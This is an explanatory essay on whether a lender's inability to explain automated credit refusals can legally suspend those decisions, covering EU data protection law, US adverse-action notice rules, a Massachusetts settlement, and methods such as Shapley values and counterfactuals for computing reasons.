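# Loss of explainability as a legal trigger for suspending automated decisions

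## Explanations, automated decisions and the ways law can stop them

Many laws give people a right to reasons when software decides something important about them. In a typical case, a woman applies for a loan online and the lender's software refuses her within seconds. She asks why, and the staff investigate but cannot tell her. Lenders in the European Union and the United States generally owe applicants some kind of answer, so this lender is probably in breach. Meanwhile, the software goes on accepting and refusing other people. Must the lender stop using it if nobody can explain why it refused her?

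Whether a loss of explainability can legally suspend automated decisions depends on what is missing from the explanation and what consequence the law attaches to that gap. Both vary much more than the phrase "right to an explanation" suggests.

An automated decision is a decision about a person that software makes, or in effect settles, without real human judgment. Many organisations keep a person in the process, but a clerk who approves every output of a scoring model without opening the file isn't exercising judgment. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) contrasts this with a bank employee who refuses a loan on an AI system's recommendation but does more than rubber-stamp it. That refusal falls outside Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, because the article covers only decisions based solely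 on automated processing. Sometimes a credit agency calculates a score and a bank issues the refusal. The EU's Court of Justice, the CJEU (2023), held that calculating the score is itself the decision when the score plays a determining role in whether the person gets credit.

### Three kinds of explanation

For legal purposes, an explanation is information that lets the affected person understand why the outcome occurred and contest it. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) add the aim of showing the person what could change to get a better result next time. Lenders use the term "explanation" for rather different things.

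A general explanation describes which data the system uses for all applicants, roughly how much each piece counts, and what a low score leads to. The lender can write it before anyone applies. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR are about this general logic. A general explanation alone does little for the refused woman, who learns that debts count against applicants but not whether hers did.

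An individual explanation gives the reasons for one person's result, such as two missed payments last year and a credit card near its limit. US lenders must state these "principal reasons" when they refuse credit. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) interprets this duty as requiring reasons that match what the model actually did.

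A counterfactual explanation states what would have changed the result. In the example that Wachter and colleagues use, the applicant earned £30,000 and would have got the loan on £45,000. Under their definition, the explanation names certain variables and the values they had, then gives other values for which the model would have returned a different score, with every other variable held constant. If *f* is the model and *x* the applicant's data, the lender looks for an *x′* as close to *x* as possible for which *f*(*x′*) is the result the applicant wanted. There are usually several such points, and the nearest may be useless to her, for example if it requires her to be younger, so Wachter and colleagues suggest offering a varied set. Counterfactuals appeal to lenders because they describe how the result depends on outside facts, and lenders can give them without revealing the model's inner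 workings.

It is also easy to read too much into a counterfactual explanation. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) describes a loan applicant who sets out to do what the counterfactual suggests, assuming it will still hold when she is two years older. She may well be right if the model is simple, but in a complex model the change in age can move her to a region where the same income is no longer enough.

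A lender may have one kind of explanation and lack another, so it makes little sense to call a system unexplainable without saying which kind is missing. EU law does not clearly separate the two. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of both how the mechanism works and the result it gave. The court added that, for a credit profile, it could be enough to tell the person how far different data would have led to a different result. Providing the formula or describing every step in the calculation would not be enough, since few people could follow either.

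### How an explanation goes missing

Explanations fail for at least five reasons, and some of the resulting gaps can never be filled.

A model may be too complex to explain. A lender might use one that combines thousands of variables, so that no short list of factors accounts for a refusal. The usual response is a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method computes after the decision. How much this helps is disputed. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) conjectures informally that a decision function with useful post-hoc explanations for every applicant must already be simple. The paper treats defining "useful" as the main difficulty. But if the conjecture is right, a better explanation tool will not provide every applicant with a useful explanation of a truly complex model. The lender can switch to a simpler model for future applicants, but that does not make past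 refusals any easier to explain. The CJEU held in 2025 that complexity cannot relieve the controller, meaning the body that decides why and how to process personal data, of the duty to explain.

The vendor may keep the explanation secret. For example, a bank may buy scores from an agency that treats its formula as a trade secret. The explanation exists, but the bank does not have it. The CJEU observed in 2023 that the firm relying on a score generally lacks this information. Disclosure fully solves the problem, even years later. Under the 2025 ruling, a controller that claims trade secrecy must give the information to the data protection regulator or a court, which then decides how much the applicant may see.

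A decision may be impossible to explain because nobody recorded the inputs or the model version. Suppose a lender retrains its model every month, keeps only the latest version, and is asked in autumn about a refusal in spring. It cannot rerun the decision, and no expert or court order can recover the data. It can only decide the application afresh. The EU AI Act, the Union's general law on AI systems, addresses this problem by requiring deployers (organisations that use a system) to keep the automatic logs of high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, they must keep the logs for at least six months, so far as they control them, so a complaint in the eighth month could still come too late. For the uses in the Act's Annex III, the duty begins on 2 December 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*.

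The explanation tool may fail. For example, it may time out on an applicant's unusual file and leave the reasons field empty. Staff can normally fix this by rerunning the tool or trying another method, provided they have kept the inputs and the model.

Finally, the stated reasons may not be faithful. For example, the notice may cite a short credit history when the output depended on the applicant's postcode. This gap is the hardest to notice because the applicant has a letter with plausible reasons. Shanklin and colleagues warn that without faithfulness, a creditor could disclose an innocuous reason when the real basis was a protected characteristic such as race or sex. The lender can correct the letter once someone finds the error, but finding it requires access to the model.

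Checking whether an explanation is faithful to the model also requires a test, and the tests can disagree. Shanklin and colleagues compare two common ones, sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Sufficiency measures how much the model's support for refusing an application falls when the tester keeps only the factors named in the explanation. Comprehensiveness measures how much that support falls when the tester deletes those factors and keeps the rest. A faithful explanation should have a low sufficiency score and a high comprehensiveness score. For example, a model might refuse anyone with either a missed payment or an exhausted credit card, and an applicant with both might receive a notice that mentions only the missed payment. If the tester keeps only the missed payment, the model still refuses, so the notice passes on sufficiency. If the tester deletes the missed payment, the model still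 refuses because of the card, so the notice fails on comprehensiveness. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the choice of test must depend on what people use the explanation for. A court ruling on whether a lender's reasons were faithful would have to make that choice too.

### What the law can do about it

The possible legal consequences, from weakest to strongest, look roughly like this.

| Consequence | Who sets it in motion | Rough speed | Effect on the system |
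|---|---|---|---|
| Order to explain | A regulator or court, usually after a complaint | Months to years | Goes on running |
| Fine or damages | A regulator fines; a court awards damages to the person harmed | Often years | Goes on running |
| Penalty payment, a sum due for each day or instance of disobedience to a court order | A court | Builds up from the court's deadline | Goes on running, at a rising cost |
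| Annulment of one decision | A court, at the request of the person affected | Months to years | Goes on running; one case returns for a new decision |
| Processing ban, an order that limits or forbids a use of personal data | A supervisory authority, the public body that enforces data protection law | Months or more of investigation, then possibly at once | Stops, wholly or in part |
| Rule forbidding use | The legislature writes it; the user of the system must obey unprompted | At once, if the user complies | Must not start or continue |

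Even the mildest remedy can be slow. In one German dispute over a credit score, the applicant complained in October 2018, the regulator decided in June 2020, and the CJEU answered the legal question in December 2023. In Austria, a court found in October 2019 that a credit agency had failed to provide the required explanation, and the applicant was still trying to enforce that finding when the CJEU ruled in February 2025. Disputes that reach the EU's highest court take longer than most, so these two are among the slowest.

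A processing ban works faster once the authority has decided, but the authority does not have to impose one. Article 58(2)(f) of the GDPR gives it the power to do so, alongside milder powers such as issuing a reprimand or ordering that the processing be brought into compliance. A trigger is stricter, because it is a fact that legally obliges someone to suspend the system or hold back a decision. Under the AI Act, for example, a deployer with reason to think that a high-risk system presents certain risks must suspend its use. According to the European Commission page, a public authority must also not use a high-risk system that it finds is missing from the EU's register. Neither rule mentions a missing explanation.

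### Separate duties and conditions of lawfulness

Whether a missing explanation can stop automated decisions depends largely on how the law classes the duty to explain. It may be a separate duty, in which case a lender that doesn't explain a refusal breaks the law but the refusal stands. Or explanation may be a condition of lawfulness, which makes that refusal and every other one with the same gap unlawful. The lender then has to supply the explanation or stop, even before a regulator contacts it, to avoid making more unlawful decisions.

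The CJEU drew this line for a different duty, record-keeping, in Case C‑60/22 (2023, available on BAILII). It held that a body that fails to keep the records the GDPR prescribes is not for that reason processing data unlawfully. Article 6 of the GDPR lists all the grounds that make processing lawful, and record-keeping is not one of them. The regulation also puts its principles and a controller's general obligations in different chapters, with different maximum fines. The maximum is €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover for breaching the principles and €10 million or 2% for breaching the obligations, whichever is higher in each case. And missing records do not by themselves show that anyone's rights have suffered. The person affected could therefore complain or seek compensation, and the regulator could order compliance, but the person had no right to have the data erased or its use restricted.

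It is less clear whether breaching a duty to explain makes a decision unlawful. In its 2023 ruling on credit scores, the CJEU listed the requirements for lawful automated decisions separately from the duties to inform people about them, which suggests that a controller can breach the information duties and still decide lawfully. However, the GDPR's first principle puts transparency in the same sentence as lawfulness and fairness, and the judges in C‑60/22 relied partly on the fact that record-keeping is not a principle. The CJEU also accepted in 2025 that people who cannot understand the reasons for a decision cannot make full use of their right to contest it. If the right to contest is a condition of a lawful decision, the explanation may have to be one too.

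### Suspension and deferral

Suspension stops the use of a system for all or many cases, temporarily or permanently. Deferral delays a single decision, or passes it to a person, while the system continues to handle the others. Suppose a lender receives 10,000 applications a month and its explanation tool returns nothing for 40 of them. With deferral, staff would review those 40 and the system would decide the other 9,960. A full suspension would delay all 10,000 unless the lender found enough people to review them.

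Whether deferral or suspension fits depends on how the explanation went missing. A lost record or a tool that fails on an unusual file affects particular people, so deferring their cases is enough. When the model is too complex to explain at all, every case has the same defect, and a lender that deferred each one would in effect have suspended the system. Deferral also fits badly when the stated reasons are unfaithful to the model, because nobody knows which cases to hold back until someone has checked the model.

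Deferral can also come after the decision. The GDPR's right to human intervention, which applies to many of the automated decisions that Article 22 permits, lets the woman who was refused ask for a person to consider her case. That person needs enough of the file to decide it without the score, because an employee who sees only the score and the word "refused" can explain the result no better than the software could.

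## Credit refusals in the United States and the duty to give reasons

In the United States, a refused loan applicant has a right to specific reasons, and the lender has a deadline for giving them. Both rules come from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which Congress passed in 1974 to ban discrimination in lending. Congress added the duty to give reasons in 1976 to discourage lenders from discriminating and to help applicants improve their credit or correct a lender's mistake. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, sets out the details in Regulation B and an official commentary on it.

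Under the notice rules, a lender that cannot explain its model has very few lawful ways to refuse anyone credit, although the rules do not require it to switch the model off.

### Which decisions need reasons, and by when

The duty applies to "adverse action", which ECOA, as printed in the United States Code's *Equal Credit Opportunity* (2020), defines as denying or revoking credit, changing the terms of an existing arrangement, or declining to lend in substantially the amount or on substantially the terms requested. Refusing more credit to a borrower who is already behind on payments doesn't count. Regulation B also excludes changes that affect all or nearly all accounts of one class, so a bank that raises the rate on every card of a certain type doesn't owe each cardholder reasons. Applicants who get the loan they asked for have no right to reasons either, so this duty doesn't stop a lender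 from approving loans as requested when its explanation tool breaks down.

The lender must tell the applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary on the notice rules, treats an application as complete once the lender has all the information it normally considers. A failed explanation tool doesn't extend the deadline, because the lender already has the information it needs to decide.

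If the decision is adverse, the lender must send the applicant an adverse action notice that either states the reasons or tells her that she has a right to ask for them. In the second case, she has 60 days to ask, and the lender has 30 days from her request to answer. A lender that announces a refusal on day 30 and receives a request on day 90 can therefore lawfully give its reasons as late as day 120.

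Counteroffers follow a different timetable. If an applicant asks for $20,000 and the lender offers $12,000, the text of Regulation B published by the CFPB requires an adverse action notice only if the applicant doesn't accept or use the credit. The lender has 90 days from the offer to send it.

### What counts as a specific reason

The notice must state the principal reasons, and they must be specific. The commentary sets no fixed number, although the CFPB considers more than four unlikely to help the applicant. The reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored, and the lender may not leave out any that was a principal reason. This supports Shanklin and colleagues' view that US law requires faithful explanations.

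The duty is otherwise modest. A lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against an applicant. It can cite "length of residence" without adding that she had moved too recently, or the age of her car even if she cannot see what that has to do with repaying a loan. She has no right to learn how much each factor weighed or what would have changed the result. In the terms of the previous section, ECOA requires a short individual explanation but not a general or counterfactual one. A lender may therefore be able to comply while using a model that nobody fully understands, if it can reliably identify the main factors behind each refusal.

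The commentary also covers lenders that combine software with human judgment. If the software's score leads to the refusal, the reasons must come from the factors in the score. If the applicant passes the scoring stage and an employee then refuses her, the reasons must come from what the employee reviewed. If the score is inconclusive and an employee refuses her after reviewing the file, the lender must draw reasons from both. An employee cannot make up for an unexplained score by picking out something that looks bad in the file afterwards, because the employee has to have made the decision.

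Lenders often use the CFPB's sample forms, which include a checklist of common reasons. In Circular 2023-03, the CFPB (2024) warned that ticking a box doesn't satisfy ECOA if the box doesn't match the actual reason. Under Regulation B, ticking the closest available factor was already insufficient if it wasn't the actual reason. The circular added examples for models that use unusual data, such as where a person shops. The CFPB has since withdrawn the circular, so the table separates its examples from those in the regulation and commentary.

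| Reason in the notice | What the lender relied on | Source of the objection |
|---|---|---|
| "Failed to achieve a qualifying score" | The factors that lowered the score | Regulation B, in force |
| "Insufficient credit references" | References from banks only | Regulation B, in force |
| "Incomplete application" | A file with gaps but enough data for a decision | Official commentary, in force |
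| "Insufficient projected income" | The applicant's profession | Circular 2023-03, withdrawn |
| "Purchasing history" | The type of shop the borrower used | Circular 2023-03, withdrawn |

A second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, may require further information in the same letter when a lender relies on a consumer report, such as a credit agency's file. It also covers employers, landlords and insurers that use such reports. A lender that used a credit score must disclose the score and generally up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one of them is the number of recent credit inquiries. But these factors may differ from the lender's own reasons for refusing credit, so under the commentary, disclosing them doesn't satisfy ECOA.

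### What a lender risks by giving no reasons

An applicant can sue for her actual losses and for punitive damages of up to $10,000, and the lender pays her legal costs if she wins. Proving a loss may be difficult, since the lender might well have refused her anyway. In a class action, total punitive damages cannot exceed $500,000 or 1% of the lender's net worth, whichever is less. A large lender that sent defective notices to 50,000 people would face at most $10 per person in punitive damages, which alone is unlikely to make it abandon a profitable model.

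Besides awarding money, courts can grant whatever equitable relief is necessary to enforce ECOA's requirements, and the US Attorney General can seek an injunction against a lender that shows a pattern of violations. A judge could presumably use these powers to forbid refusals by a model whose reasons the lender cannot give, but someone would first have to bring a case, and the order would be at the judge's discretion. ECOA's liability provisions don't make an unexplained refusal void or require anyone to suspend the model. The statute therefore treats the explanation as a separate duty rather than a condition of a lawful refusal.

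Litigation can also reveal whether the stated reasons were true. ECOA expressly preserves the use of discovery, the process by which one side obtains the other's documents, to learn the lender's standards for granting credit. An applicant who suspects that her letter is inaccurate generally has five years to sue, and she can use discovery to try to find out what the model used.

Lenders have two defences relevant to missing reasons. One protects a lender that followed an official CFPB rule or interpretation in good faith, even if a court later finds it invalid. Since the commentary describes acceptable methods for selecting reasons, a lender that uses one of them has some protection.

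The other defence, in section 1002.16(c) of Regulation B, covers inadvertent errors. A defective or late notice is not a violation if the lender shows that it resulted from an unintentional mechanical, electronic or clerical error that occurred despite procedures reasonably designed to prevent it. The lender must also correct the error as soon as possible after discovering it. A server crash could qualify, but the defence is much harder to apply to a model that regularly produces refusals without reasons, because a lender that knows about the problem and keeps using the model would struggle to show that later failures were inadvertent.

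### Did the CFPB ban unexplainable models?

In May 2022, the CFPB concluded in Circular 2022-03, *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), that ECOA and Regulation B "do not permit" lenders to use complex algorithms if this leaves them unable to give specific and accurate reasons for refusing credit. A lender could not defend itself by arguing that its technology was too complicated to understand.

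The CFPB noted in a footnote that post-hoc explanations only approximate the model, and that lenders would have to validate those approximations, which might be impossible with less interpretable models. So using an explanation tool would not have been enough if the lender couldn't check its accuracy.

The law firm Cooley read the circular cautiously in *CFPB Warns Complex Consumer Credit Decision Models May Violate ECOA* (2022), advising that lenders may violate the act if they use a model so complex that they cannot state why they refused someone. That is close to a ban, but lenders could still use a very complex model if they could extract accurate reasons from it. This was easier than explaining the whole model because the notice required only modest content.

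The CFPB's wording also went a little further than the statute. Under ECOA, a lender breaks the law when it takes adverse action and fails to provide the reasons as required. Running the model is not itself a breach. Suppose a lender uses an opaque model only to choose people to approve, and has an employee decide every other application afresh. The lender can explain every refusal, so it complies with the notice rules even though nobody can explain the approvals. The circular's condition wouldn't apply to this lender either, but readers could easily think it did because the circular refers to the *use* of algorithms.

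The practical result is much the same on either reading for a lender that uses the model to refuse people credit and cannot find the reasons. Each such refusal creates a duty that the lender knows it cannot perform, so it has to stop refusing people that way to obey the law. The CFPB didn't need a new prohibition to reach this conclusion, because it follows from the duty to give accurate reasons.

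Circular 2022-03 could not itself ban anything, though. The CFPB describes its circulars as general statements of policy that impose no legal requirements on outside parties. It uses them to tell enforcement agencies how it reads the law. A lender that ignored the circular risked an enforcement case, but the agency would have had to win that case under ECOA and Regulation B.

### What remains after the withdrawal

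The CFPB withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025. According to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page, it withdrew Circular 2023-03 the same day. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy organisation, counts 67 withdrawn documents, including these two (NCLC, 2025).

In *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), the CFPB gave general reasons for withdrawing the whole group of documents. It said it would issue guidance only where this was necessary and reduced the burden on firms. It was also cutting back its enforcement, and it saw no reason to keep the documents merely because firms might have relied on them. The CFPB criticized its guidance in general, including by saying that many documents departed from the statutes, but it did not specifically object to either circular on credit refusals. It left open whether it would reissue some of the guidance later.

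The withdrawal therefore doesn't establish that an unexplainable refusal is lawful. ECOA still requires specific reasons, Regulation B the principal ones, and the commentary accurate ones. None makes an exception for complex software. Lenders now face a lower risk that the CFPB will pursue them, but other bodies can still act. The CFPB cited its overlap with other federal regulators and the states as a reason for doing less.

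A year later the CFPB changed Regulation B itself. Its final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), published on 22 April, covers disparate impact (a neutral practice that disadvantages a protected group), statements that discourage people from applying, and special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. NCLC lists the same three major changes, and the duty to give reasons isn't among them. The commentary on the CFPB's website still contained the notice requirements in August 2026, a month after the rule took effect. The CFPB could not have removed the basic duty by regulation, because the duty is in the statute.

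The rule limits what an applicant can do with an accurate reason for refusal. Suppose her notice cites the loan default rate at her former college. Under the old regulation, she could argue that this factor disadvantaged Black applicants without good justification, whatever the lender intended. Under the revised regulation, that argument fails and she must show intentional discrimination. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, the rule has been in force since 21 July 2026, and the groups challenging it in a federal court in Washington did not ask for a preliminary injunction. The written arguments in that case run until 12 January 2027.

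### The Earnest settlement

Two months after the CFPB withdrew its circulars, Massachusetts used the same federal notice rules against a lender. In *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025), the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office announced on 10 July 2025 that it had settled with Earnest Operations, which makes and refinances student loans. The state alleged violations of its own consumer protection law, partly on the ground that Earnest had violated ECOA. Earnest denied all the allegations, and no court ruled on them.

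The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, the settlement document, describes how employees allegedly gave refused applicants the wrong reasons. Employees chose one to three reasons from a drop-down menu. Various versions of the menu left out education-related factors that the models used, such as the applicant's degree type, the school's rank and its "cohort default rate", the average rate at which its former students default on loans. If the actual reason was missing, employees selected a different one. An applicant whose school had counted against her could therefore have received a normal-looking letter that gave a different reason.

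Earnest later introduced a model to generate the reasons automatically. When it failed to produce a specific reason, the company sent the application to an employee to work out why the lending model had refused it. According to the state, the employee had no insight into the lending model's decision either.

The settlement required Earnest to pay $2.5 million and change how it explains refusals. It had to adopt methods to ensure it uses interpretable models for credit decisions, confirm its systems for producing reasons are accurate, and make it possible to validate every reason in every notice. It also had to keep each applicant's data and the model's prediction in an accessible form, and retain documentation of its algorithmic decisions for four years.

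The requirement to use interpretable models goes beyond ECOA, which mandates accurate reasons but not a particular type of model. It is also the closest thing in the settlement to a ban, because Earnest would have to replace any model that was not interpretable or make it interpretable. But the settlement doesn't define "interpretable", identify a model that fails the requirement or set a date for taking one out of use. Earnest had 180 days to review its compliance and another 90 to correct any problems it found.

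The settlement did not order Earnest to switch off a model, even temporarily. It barred Earnest from using a school's rank or cohort default rate as inputs, and from automatically refusing non-citizens without a green card. These restrictions addressed discrimination, not missing explanations. Earnest had already removed the default rate from its refinancing model in September 2017, and had used the immigration rule only until June 2023.

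The settlement contains a list of "trigger events", which include changes to a model and credible complaints from employees. When one occurs, Earnest must run additional tests for discrimination, but it doesn't have to suspend the model during testing.

The $2.5 million payment covered all the allegations, so it is difficult to tell how much of it related to the notices. Because Earnest agreed to the terms, we also can't tell from the case whether a judge would have ordered more. The case does show that a state regulator could allege inaccurate reasons and obtain a commitment to interpretable models while leaving the lending system running.

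### A day when the explanation tool fails

Suppose a lender receives 1,000 complete applications on one day. Its model approves 700 and refuses 300, but the tool that generates reasons for refusals has stopped working. The lender first has to sort the applications, because many don't depend on the tool.

In this example, 650 of the 700 approvals are for the full amount on the terms requested, and the other 50 are offers of smaller loans. The lender can send all 700 at once. Of the 300 refusals, 40 result from a fixed rule, such as automatic refusal after a recent bankruptcy. The commentary requires the lender to disclose that specific factor, which it knows without using the tool. The model refused the other 260 people on the basis of their scores.

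| Group | Number | What can go out that day | When the adverse action notice is due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved as requested | 650 | The approval | Not required |
| Offered a smaller loan | 50 | The offer | Within 90 days of the offer, unless the applicant accepts |
| Refused under a fixed rule | 40 | The refusal, with the rule's factor as the reason | By day 30 |
| Refused on the score | 260 | A refusal that tells the applicant she can ask for reasons | By day 30; reasons within 30 days of a request |

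For the 260, the lender's simplest option is to wait and repair the tool. If it has kept the applicants' data and the version of the model it used, it can calculate the reasons a week later and send complete notices well before day 30. The applicants will have to wait, but the lender will not have broken any rule.

If the repair takes longer, the lender can send refusals that offer the reasons on request. If an applicant waits the full 60 days before asking, the lender could have until day 120 to answer. But an applicant who asks the next day is entitled to an answer within 30 days, so the lender cannot plan on having four months. The method is also risky if the reasons may never be recoverable, because the lender would be promising an explanation it might not have.

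Human review can solve the problem even if the tool never works again, provided the reviewers set the scores aside and decide each application anew. The reasons for any refusal would then be the factors they considered, and some of the 260 applicants might get their loans. At half an hour per application, the work would take 130 hours, or about four working days for a team of four. If the reviewers only guess why the model refused each person, the lender would be in the position that Massachusetts described in the Earnest case.

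The lender may be able to make some applicants a counteroffer. It could offer $5,000 to a person who asked for $10,000, and if she accepted, it would not have to give reasons for refusing the rest. If she didn't, it would have 90 days from the offer to send the notice. This only makes sense for applicants to whom the lender is willing to lend something, because a counteroffer that nobody could sensibly accept would delay the explanation without helping the applicant.

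Finally, the lender could miss the deadline and send the notices late. It might then rely on the defence for inadvertent errors, if it had reasonable safeguards and corrected the failure promptly. A one-day outage is a good example of an electronic error, but it is a weak excuse for a notice that is still missing a month later. The lender cannot meet the deadline by ticking whichever reason on the form seems closest.

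The rules don't require the lender to switch off the model the next morning, so it can continue to approve people while it repairs the tool. But if score-based refusals continue at the same daily rate, 7,800 will be waiting after 30 days, and the first will have reached the deadline. Unless the lender has enough staff to take over those decisions, it will then have to replace the model or stop accepting applications it might need to refuse.

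## How reasons are computed for complex credit models, and what firms do when they fail

When a lender refuses someone because of a credit score, US law requires it to state the principal reasons, so it has to turn the score into a short list of factors. Most tools do this by comparing the applicant with a reference, such as the average applicant, and measuring how many points each difference took off the score. The choice of reference can change the list. In complex models, several factors can lower the score jointly, and the way the tool divides those lost points among them can also change the list.

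### From a simple score to a list of reasons

In the simplest credit scores, each factor adds or subtracts points regardless of the others. Consider this invented example:

score = 600 − 2 × card utilisation (%) − 30 × missed payments + 3 × years of credit history

One applicant has a card utilisation of 60%, meaning she has used 60% of her credit card limit. She has also missed two payments and has four years of credit history. She scores 600 − 120 − 60 + 12 = 432, and the lender refuses her.

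To find the reasons, the lender calculates each factor's contribution:

contribution = weight × (applicant's value − reference value)

The weight is the number of points for each unit of the factor, such as −30 for each missed payment. The table compares her first with the average applicant and then with someone the lender approved.

| Factor | Refused applicant | Average applicant | Contribution | Approved applicant | Contribution |
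|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card utilisation | 60% | 35% | −50 | 15% | −90 |
| Missed payments | 2 | 1 | −30 | 0 | −60 |
| Years of history | 4 | 6 | −6 | 25 | −63 |
| Score | 432 | 518 | −86 in total | 645 | −213 in total |

In both comparisons, the contributions add up to the difference between the two scores, and utilisation ranks first. But if the lender states only two reasons, the second is missed payments in one comparison and short credit history in the other, although her file and the formula are the same. If she is told that her history is too short, she may wait for it to lengthen without realising how much another missed payment would hurt her score.

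Under the CFPB's official commentary on Regulation B, a lender may identify its reasons by comparing the applicant's score on each factor with a group average. The group can be all applicants or only those whose total score was at or slightly above the pass mark. The lender may also use any other method that gives results substantially similar to one of these.

The approved applicant in the table scored 645, so she could represent the second group only if the pass mark were just below that, say 640. If the pass mark were 540, the lender would have to use people who scored just above 540. Suppose these people had, on average, used 30% of their limit, missed one payment and had ten years of history. The contributions would then be −60, −30 and −18, and missed payments would again come second. If the lender used the 645-point borrower instead, it would get a different second reason, so it would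 be hard to call the results substantially similar.

With a pass mark of 640, both comparisons in the table are acceptable, even though they rank the reasons differently. In the second, however, the applicant lost 63 points for short history and 60 for missed payments, so a lender that named only the top two factors would risk leaving out a principal reason. Naming all three would avoid this.

### Shapley values and factors that interact

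A complex model often has no fixed weight for each factor, because the effect of one can depend on another. Suppose the lender changes the formula to subtract another 40 points from anyone who has used more than half of their limit and also missed at least two payments. The refused applicant's score falls to 392, while the average applicant's stays at 518. The gap is now 126 points, 40 of which come from the two factors acting together.

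Shapley values, named after the economist Lloyd Shapley, are a common way to divide such points. The method starts with the reference applicant's values and replaces them with the refused applicant's, one factor at a time. It records how much the score changes at each step, repeats this for every possible order, and averages the results. In symbols, the Shapley value of factor *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

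Here *n* is the number of factors and *S* is a set of factors replaced before *i*. The sum covers every set that doesn't contain *i*, including the empty one. The term *v*(*S*) is the score when the factors in *S* have the refused applicant's values and the rest have the reference values, so the second bracket is the change in score from replacing *i*. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the factors in *S* come before *i*.

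In the example, replacing utilisation first lowers the score by 50 points, and replacing missed payments afterwards lowers it by another 70, because the extra 40-point penalty applies only once both are in place. In the reverse order, missed payments lower the score by 30 points and utilisation by 90. Each sequence occurs in half of the possible orders, so the average contributions are −70 for utilisation and −50 for missed payments. Credit history remains at −6, and the three contributions add up to −126. Without the extra penalty, the method would give the same contributions as the simple formula.

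The total is exact, but the equal split of the 40 points is a convention. Neither factor alone would have lowered her score by those points, so no further test of the model can determine how many belong to each.

The number of combinations to score also grows quickly, from eight with three factors to more than a billion with 30. SHAP, a widely used family of tools based on Shapley values, therefore relies on estimates or on shortcuts that suit particular types of model. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey in which the explanation methods UK financial institutions used most were SHAP and feature importance, which measures how much a model relies on each factor.

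Replacing one factor at a time can create applicants who could not exist. If the reference applicant has 25 years of credit history, the tool may combine this with the refused applicant's age of 22. The model's training data includes no one like that, so its score may mean very little. Some versions of the method use only realistic combinations, but they can assign points to a factor the model does not use because that factor tends to accompany one it does use. This is a particular problem for a US lender, whose stated reasons must relate to factors it actually scored.

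LIME, another common tool, makes small changes to the refused applicant's data instead of using a reference applicant. It runs the model on each altered version and fits a simpler model to the results. The factors with the most influence in the simpler model become the reasons. They are only as accurate as the simpler model's approximation of the original, which holds only for people with similar data.

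### What would have changed the result

A counterfactual tool finds changes that would bring an applicant's score up to the pass mark. Under the original formula, the refused applicant needs another 108 points to reach a pass mark of 540. She could get them by reducing her utilisation from 60% to 6%, or to 36% if both missed payments dropped off her record. She could also get them by waiting 36 years for a longer credit history. To pick the smallest change, someone has to decide how a percentage point of utilisation compares with a year of waiting.

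Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that this kind of answer may suit ordinary customers better than a technical explanation, and the EU's highest court has accepted that it may be enough for a credit profile. A US lender cannot rely on it alone. The first option mentions only utilisation, so a notice based on it would leave out a principal reason, the missed payments, which lowered the applicant's score by 30 points relative to the average.

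### How accurate are the computed reasons?

An explanation tool can apply its own formula correctly and still misrepresent the model. FinRegLab, a US research organisation, and researchers at Stanford University tested for this in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2022), using consumer credit models and explanation tools from seven companies, along with open-source ones. They changed the factors a tool had named and measured whether the model's prediction moved more than when they changed randomly chosen factors.

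Some of the tools identified factors that mattered to the predictions, including in complex models. But no tool performed best on every test, and the results depended on how people chose and used the tools. The test of whether the identified factors mattered was better at detecting irrelevant reasons than omitted ones. A tool could pass by naming two important factors while leaving out a third that had counted against the applicant just as much.

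Explanation tools can also contradict each other. Krishna and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 84% had encountered conflicting explanations. They often chose the method they preferred because they had no agreed way to tell which one was right. Two competent employees at a lender could therefore write letters giving different reasons for the same refusal.

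Pérez-Cruz and colleagues describe further weaknesses. Small changes to the input can produce very different explanations, and there is no universally accepted way to measure whether an explanation is correct or complete. They also cite research that found post-hoc explanations unsuitable for disputes in which the explanation's provider and recipient have opposing interests, because such explanations are ambiguous and easy to manipulate. A credit refusal can easily become this kind of dispute, since the lender chooses the tool and the applicant may want to prove discrimination.

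Newer work has not removed the difficulty. Shanklin and colleagues found in 2026 that two standard tests of faithfulness can give opposite results, so even a lender that tests its reasons carefully may not get a clear answer. Computed reasons become more doubtful as the number of interactions and overlapping factors increases. For the additive score above, by contrast, anyone can check the arithmetic once the lender discloses the weights and the reference group.

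When building a credit model, a lender can constrain it so that the lender's explanation tool is less likely to generate reasons that make no sense to the applicant. For example, the lender could prevent the model from ever raising a score because of an additional missed payment. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues mention a 2025 proposal to constrain a credit model's internal logic during training, which aims to improve both its predictions and its interpretability.

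### Reasons written by language models

A lender could use a language model to turn a computed list of reasons into a readable letter. This is fairly safe if the lender checks the letter against the list. The reasons are much harder to check when the model both assesses the application and explains its own decision.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn that a language model's explanation can be appealing without reflecting how the model reached its answer. Researchers have begun to trace the steps inside these models, but only partially. Language models also generate words partly at random, so the same application can get a different answer the second time. A lender that reruns an application to find out why it refused someone last month may therefore explain a different result.

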